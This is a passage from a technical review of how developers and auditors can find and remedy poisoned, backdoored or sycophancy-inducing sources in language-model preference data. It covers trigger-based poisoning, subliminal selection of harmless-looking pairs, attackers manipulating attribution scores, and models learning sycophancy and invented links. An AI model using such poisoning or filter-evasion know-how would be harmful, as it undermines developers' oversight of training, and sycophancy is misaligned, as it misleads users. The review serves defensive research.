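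RepT's near-perfect figures come from a favourable test design. Every test prompt contained the trigger, and every poisoned example's prompt began with the same trigger. An auditor with several such prompts could probably notice the shared text and search the training data for it. The test also measured whether a method recognises planted examples, not whether removing them repairs the model. It did not include preference pairs, where the information is in the contrast between two responses.

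Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, did retrain. They hid 97 or 65 unsafe answers among about 41,600 ordinary chats, which is 0.23% or 0.16% of the data (the paper's figure of "below 0.025%" does not match these counts). Their method, DABUF, compares gradients much as LESS does. When they started from the model's long harmful answers, the many harmless words in them obscured the signal. They therefore used a classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked these by hand, and searched for other examples with similar gradients.

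DABUF ranked the examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, better than the WildGuard classifier did, with an average precision of 52% versus 44.5%. WildGuard did better on the more explicit examples from XSTest, with 86% versus 74%. Pan and colleagues then removed the 100 examples each method ranked highest, retrained, and counted the harmful answers to 30 or 20 test prompts.

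| Data removed | Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat (of 30) | Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat (of 30) | Llama 3 8B, XSTest (of 20) | Gemma 2 9B, XSTest (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 27 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama Guard's top 100 | 27 | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| WildGuard's top 100 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| DABUF's top 100 | 26 | 20 | 1 | 3 |

DABUF gave the lowest count each time, but its lead over WildGuard was only one to four prompts, too little to establish which is better. Its lead over Llama Guard, another classifier, was larger on XSTest with Llama 3. Both methods removed 57 unsafe examples, but the retrained model gave 10 harmful answers after Llama Guard's removals and 1 after DABUF's. Variation between training runs may explain some of this gap, but the gap also fits the finding that some bad examples do more damage than others. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, also reports that in one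 setting, removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS made models safer than removing WildGuard's top 30.

A filter that finds most of the poison may still leave enough to cause harm. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments on planted bad career advice, training a model on a random 5% of the bad examples (about 295), with no good data mixed in, made it slightly more misaligned than training on all 5,900. But the bad examples that Rosser and Lee's judge missed did no measurable harm when mixed with thousands of ordinary conversations. How much poison a filter can safely miss therefore depends on what else is in the mixture.

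All these tests used supervised data. The closest evidence for preference pairs comes from Min and colleagues, who used influence functions to detect planted label flips but needed a validation set without the bias. Pan and colleagues warn that attackers could also manipulate influence estimates to hide unsafe examples.

### Ordinary pairs that add up

Even perfect labels and harmless text don't guarantee a harmless dataset. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed this with logit-linear selection, the method that Blank and colleagues later used to look for sycophantic pairs in OLMo 3's data. It starts from an instruction $s$ that describes a trait and gives every existing pair a score:

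$$w(s) = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}$$

The score is positive if the instruction makes a model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Most of these pairs have no visible connection to the trait, yet a model trained on them with DPO acquires it. Some models answered in a language that did not appear in the data, and others adopted a different persona. The effects also appeared in models from different families than the model that computed the scores.

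The explanation is that a model's log-probabilities behave approximately like dot products:

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \psi(x,y),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

The vector $\psi$ represents the prompt and response, and $\phi$ represents the instruction. Almost any pair then points slightly towards or away from almost any trait. In an ordinary dataset these small contributions largely cancel, but in a selected subset they point the same way and add up.

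A rough calculation shows why checks on single pairs can miss this. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and an attacker keeps the top 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Their average score is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A single pair with that score proves nothing, because about one in 70 pairs in the original data scores at least as high. But the average of 25,000 random pairs would almost never be more than 0.02 standard deviations from zero, so the subset as a whole is extremely unusual. An auditor can detect this by averaging the scores within each source, but only if they suspect the right trait, because the formula requires an instruction for that trait.

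### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to work out the instruction from the data. Their method, SALVE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a system prompt that fits the dataset as well as possible:

1. It trains a soft prompt, a series of vectors that takes the place of a written system prompt, to minimise the training loss on the dataset.
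2. It asks the model to put the soft prompt into words.
3. It builds the answer up sentence by sentence, each time keeping the candidates with the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

For preference data, the loss is the DPO loss. If the reference is the same model without a prompt, the margin inside that loss equals $\beta\, w(s)$. SALVE then looks for the instruction under which the pairs have high selection scores. The auditor could not find this instruction before.

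To test this, the researchers used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from the Tülu 2.5 preference data, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. A language model then read each recovered prompt and predicted how training on the data would change behaviour. Another language model checked whether the prediction matched the hidden trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs recovered a prompt from which the predicting model could usually identify the trait. The match scores for random pairs were close to zero.

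Unlike attribution, SALVE needs neither a bad output nor a suspected trait. However, the dataset in its preference test consisted entirely of selected pairs. In a full mixture, one prompt may capture only the most prominent effect, such as longer answers, and miss a small poisoned part. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the data and finding a separate prompt for each part. An auditor could divide it by source, which would work best if the selected pairs were concentrated in one source.

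The recovered prompts also contain invented details. One correctly described flattery but added strong opinions about carbohydrates. In experiments with number sequences, SALVE recovered the hidden trait even from datasets that had hardly changed the models trained on them. A suspicious prompt is therefore a reason to retrain without the source, but it doesn't prove that the source changes the model.

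Draganov and colleagues found that poison can survive even data-level defences designed with full knowledge of the attack, so checks on the data alone can miss it.

### Which method finds which poison

The table summarizes these results. Three entries are based on experiments with preference data: attribution of label flips, outlier tests on triggered image pairs, and SALVE on selected pairs. The entry for attribution after a trigger comes from supervised fine-tuning, and the rest follow from how the methods work.

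| Method | Label flips in one source | Behaviour with an unknown trigger | Poison spread over many sources | Ordinary pairs selected for a joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-source-out | Yes, if the tests cover the behaviour | No | Rarely, because of masking | Yes, if they form one source and the tests cover the trait |
| Random subsets of sources | Yes, if the tests cover the behaviour | No | Possibly, if some subsets are small enough | Possibly, if the tests cover the trait |
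| Anomaly tests between sources | Yes, if most sources are sound and the tests cover the behaviour | No | No, if the sources are similarly affected | Only if few sources contain them and the tests cover the trait |
| Outlier tests on single pairs | Only conspicuous flips | At most 24% caught at 5% false alarms, in image data | Same as for one source | Unlikely |
| Attribution | Partly, with an unbiased validation set | Only once someone has seen a triggered output | Yes, given a bad output and distinctive pairs | Unlikely for single pairs; source averages may help if the trait is known |
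| SALVE | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes, when they made up the whole dataset |

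## How should an auditor combine the methods, and what should follow a flag?

An auditor should begin with checks that need no training and save full retraining for the few sources that look suspicious. No published audit appears to follow all six of the steps below, though researchers have tried most of them separately.

1. Record the origin of every pair: its prompt dataset, the models that wrote the responses, the annotator or judge, and any older dataset it came from. The auditor can then divide the mixture in several ways. Keeping these records takes little effort during collection, but nobody may be able to reconstruct them later. The typical error is to count copies of the same data as separate sources.
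2. Describe what each source rewards. This suggests which behaviours to test, including some that nobody had thought of. It takes embeddings or activations for every pair and some calls to a language model, but no preference training. A description covers only what is visible in the text, so it can miss a tendency that is spread thinly over many pairs.
3. Test whole sources on behaviour measures chosen in advance. Adapters or smaller models, trained on random subsets of the sources, show which sources are worth a full test. About 24 short runs may be enough for six sources. The main risk is missing an effect that appears only in full training.
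4. Score the pairs inside the flagged sources. If a few pairs cause most of the effect, the developer can repair those and keep the rest. For a mixture the size of OLMo 2's, scoring costs tens to hundreds of dollars. High scores often go to pairs that display the behaviour, which aren't always the pairs that cause it.
5. Confirm the result with full retraining, using random removals of the same size as a control. With four seeds for each, that makes eight runs per source. So few seeds will often miss effects smaller than about 4 points.
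6. Remove sources together to look for masking. Each group needs another eight runs. The typical error is to test only flagged sources, when masking is exactly what keeps a source from being flagged. The groups should include unflagged sources that share a generating model, a judge or an older dataset.

For six sources, with one flagged source and one suspicious group, this takes 20 full runs, including four on the complete mixture. Removing every source in turn would take 52 runs.

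The full retraining should use new seeds and new test prompts, because the largest effect measured in the short runs may be partly due to chance. Even if six sources have no effect, when each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will average about 1.3 points.

### Sources that share ancestors

Two datasets with different names can contain the same data. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), data written entirely from scratch are scarce, and most datasets used after initial training derive from one another. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) searched collections of instruction data for exact copies that had arrived by more than one route, and found redundancy rates of 5.30% and 46.48% in two of them. These are not preference datasets, but developers borrow data in similar ways when they build preference datasets.

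When sources share preference pairs, removing one source can hide its influence because the others still supply the same pairs. An auditor can use a record of which datasets each source was built from to choose which sources to remove together, since testing every combination of many sources would be impractical.

Incomplete records can block other checks too. Blank and colleagues could not compare the sycophancy of the models behind Tülu 3's chosen and rejected responses because the dataset does not specify which model wrote each response.

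### Reading what a source rewards

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that needs only the pairs and an ordinary text-embedding model:

1. Convert both responses in each pair to embeddings, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
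3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the feature in words.
4. Ask another language model to look for the described feature in 300 other pairs, and discard descriptions that don't match.
5. Estimate how each feature affects the choice between responses $A$ and $B$.

The last step uses a logistic regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

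Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in $A$ relative to $B$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Without $\ell$, a general preference for long answers would make every feature of long answers look popular. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in the response's chance of winning.

They applied the method to seven preference datasets. These are some of the features they found:

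| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A developer who mixes HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena combines opposite preferences about refusal. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found some in which an unsafe answer had beaten a correct refusal of a toxic request.

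The sustainability result shows why an auditor has to read examples. Sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, but an auditor who hadn't read them could mistake the result for hostility to environmental concerns. Even so, a reward model could learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

The features capture about two-thirds of what a fine-tuned reward model can predict about the choices. The study also excludes questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. An auditor could not use its method to find a source that rewards wrong answers to maths problems.

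One part of the study is an actual meta-analysis of preference data, with annotators in place of medical trials. Each Community Alignment annotator $a$ gets a separate coefficient for a feature, drawn from a common distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Annotators disagreed most over paragraphs and bulleted lists, with a $\tau$ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next largest disagreement. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor could then compute a deleted residual for each annotator. However, the coefficients only describe annotators' choices and don't show what a model learns from them.

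### Reading the data through the model

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla et al.) uses the activations of the model that will be trained, so its features are concepts that this model already represents. The method needs the model's weights and a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations.

One view of the data starts from a concept in the responses and finds the groups of pairs that reward it. The other starts from a type of prompt and shows what the chosen responses do differently there, though its predictions were less accurate. This view can separate a source that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. Movva and colleagues' features come from the responses alone, so one feature could cover both kinds of refusal.

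For the view that starts from responses, Bhalla and colleagues keep only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. Pure noise passes this check half the time, so the auditor still has to consider the size of each effect.

The prompt view uncovered a problem that an auditor measuring only refusals, sycophancy and harmful compliance would have missed. After DPO on the OLMo 3 data, a Llama model gave more web links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented.

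Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits, such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the training prompts. The model learned these traits, and several interventions greatly reduced them. This confirms that the interventions can work when the developer knows the unwanted trait and can build a good detector for it. Goodfire, the company behind the research, is building the method into a commercial platform, so independent replication would be valuable.

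Neither method reliably detects sycophancy like OLMo 3's, which was not visible in the preference pairs. An unremarkable description therefore does not justify skipping the source tests.

### A flag is not a verdict

A source can dominate refusals because it is the only safety data in the mixture. In the invented mixture of 100,000 pairs, removing 3,000 safety pairs lowered over-refusal from 15% to 8%. Suppose it also lowered refusals of dangerous requests from 94% to 60%. The source causes most of the over-refusal, but dropping it would make the model worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which the source was included to teach. The measure of that ability, $d'$, would fall from 2.6 to 1.7.

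It might be better to add harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, since removing such examples greatly increased over-refusal in Shayegani and colleagues' experiments. The developer could also add a second safety dataset. The first might then stop being dominant even with its pairs unchanged, because dominance depends on what else is in the mixture.

Some flags reflect only differences in taste. A pool of annotators who like paragraphs would be anomalous in Community Alignment but would need no correction. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising such harmless features instead of averaging them, but not personalising political or value-laden ones.

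### Keep, reweight, relabel, regenerate or drop

| Response | When it fits | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The source does necessary work and no better data exist | The unwanted behaviour remains |
| Reweight | The source is useful but too influential | The behaviour may change much less than the weight |
| Relabel | Identifiable pairs have wrong labels | The new labels can overcorrect |
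| Regenerate | The models that wrote the responses cause the behaviour | The new models bring their own habits |
| Drop | The source adds little else, or someone poisoned it | The model loses everything else the source taught |

Reweighting multiplies a source's part of the loss by a constant. Halving the weight may not halve the effect. In Blank and colleagues' tests with different amounts of delta-learning data, training on 50,000 pairs produced 72% of the rise in sycophancy that 100,000 pairs did. Using fewer pairs isn't quite the same as lowering the weight, but a developer should try several weights instead of assuming that the effect is proportional to the weight.

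Relabelling a few pairs can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Chatbot Arena data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy on safety questions was 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. After they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test. Dropping the whole dataset would have discarded its useful data on ordinary conversation. But this result is for a reward model and doesn't show whether an assistant trained with it would refuse too much. In OLMo 2, swapping labels slightly reduced maths performance.

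Regenerating responses keeps the prompts but replaces the teacher models that wrote the answers. This suits a source like OLMo 3's delta-learning part, where the choice of teachers strongly affected the results. Replacing its 125,000 pairs means generating 250,000 responses. A less sycophantic pair of teachers isn't automatically better, since reversing the two Qwen teachers also lowered exam accuracy.

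Any of these remedies can change related behaviours. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emojis, it usually used less of the others too. Detectors based on sparse autoencoder features had narrower side effects but also reduced the targeted formatting less. The developer should therefore repeat all the behaviour tests and test general ability after applying a remedy.

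### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

A developer can also keep all the data and change what training rewards. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 scoring criteria. They used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward for a response is a weighted sum of its scores:

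$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \beta_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored and ranked candidate responses using the constitution as a guide. A regression then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The developer can read and change these weights, whereas in an ordinary reward model an incentive toward sycophancy would be hidden among the parameters.

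In an invented example with two criteria, an agreeing response scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for sycophancy, while a correcting response scores 3.5 and 0. With weights of 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for sycophancy, the agreeing response wins 4.4 to 3.5. If the developer changes the sycophancy weight to −0.5, the agreeing response loses 3.0 to 3.5.

One can't always tell from a single response whether agreement is sincere, so the judge compares that response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance changes.

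Gaebler and colleagues used the modified reward to pick the best candidate response for each prompt, then fine-tuned the models on those responses. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The training texts were poems and maths solutions, but the difference also shrank for arguments.

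The penalty does not remove conflicts between goals. On requests where the more helpful answer was also less safe, a higher weight on helpfulness made the models both more helpful and more harmful. Some fine-tuned models also scored lower on general tests than before training. The developer still cannot directly control behaviours that no criterion covers. Reinforcement learning might also exploit mistakes in the scoring that this simpler training did not.

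The experiments didn't use a mixture of preference sources, but an auditor could fit the weights separately to each source and compare the sycophancy coefficients. This would reveal a source whose labels favour agreement, but probably not OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, for the same reason that a description would not reveal them.

Changing the training objective has had mixed results against sycophancy that no single pair displays. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward, but this only brought general sycophancy back to roughly the SFT level, and a very strong penalty lowered benchmark scores. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead penalised DPO's preference margin for depending on the model's internal representation of sycophancy. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced sycophancy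 and preserved general abilities without changing the preference data, whereas changing only the data had failed to reduce sycophancy. Such training can change the representation, so a developer who monitors sycophancy with a probe should refit the probe afterwards.

### When the auditor is outside the developer

An outside auditor who has only the finished model can measure its behaviour but can't attribute it to a source. Query access to the SFT checkpoint would be enough to show whether the behaviour grew after supervised fine-tuning, but tracing it to a source requires the data.

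| Step | What the developer would have to disclose | What an outsider can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Record origins | Dataset, generating models, judge and ancestry of each pair | Search for copies, if the pairs are public |
| Describe sources | The pairs, grouped by source | Describe any public datasets the developer names |
| Test whole sources | The pairs, the SFT checkpoint and the training recipe | Run the test on another open model |
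| Score pairs | The pairs and the weights of the SFT checkpoint and final model | Score them with another model, less reliably |
| Confirm by retraining | The same as for testing sources, plus compute or results from runs the auditor designed | Nothing equivalent |
| Remove sources together | The same as for confirmation, plus the records of shared origin | Nothing equivalent |

Ai2 has released most of this for OLMo 3: the individual chosen and rejected responses, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and the evaluation suite. This let Goodfire's researchers change one part of the training and compare the result with the official checkpoints. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o describe the suspected ratings only in words, so outside researchers can't use them to repeat the training without those ratings.

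An auditor without checkpoints can still use Movva and colleagues' method, because it needs only the preference pairs. The auditor can also train another model on the data, but the results may not carry over to the developer's model. If the auditor lacks compute, they can ask the developer to do the retraining. The auditor should then choose the sources, seeds and random removals, keep the test prompts secret until training is over, and require results from every run. Otherwise the developer could repeat an unfavourable test until the result improved.

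Some preference data come from private conversations, which a developer may be unable to share. The developer could run the tests internally and publish the estimated effect and variance for each source, with an anonymous label in place of the source's name. Outsiders could recalculate the residuals and see whether one source stands out. They would still have to trust the developer's measurements, unless an independent auditor could repeat some of the runs inside the company.
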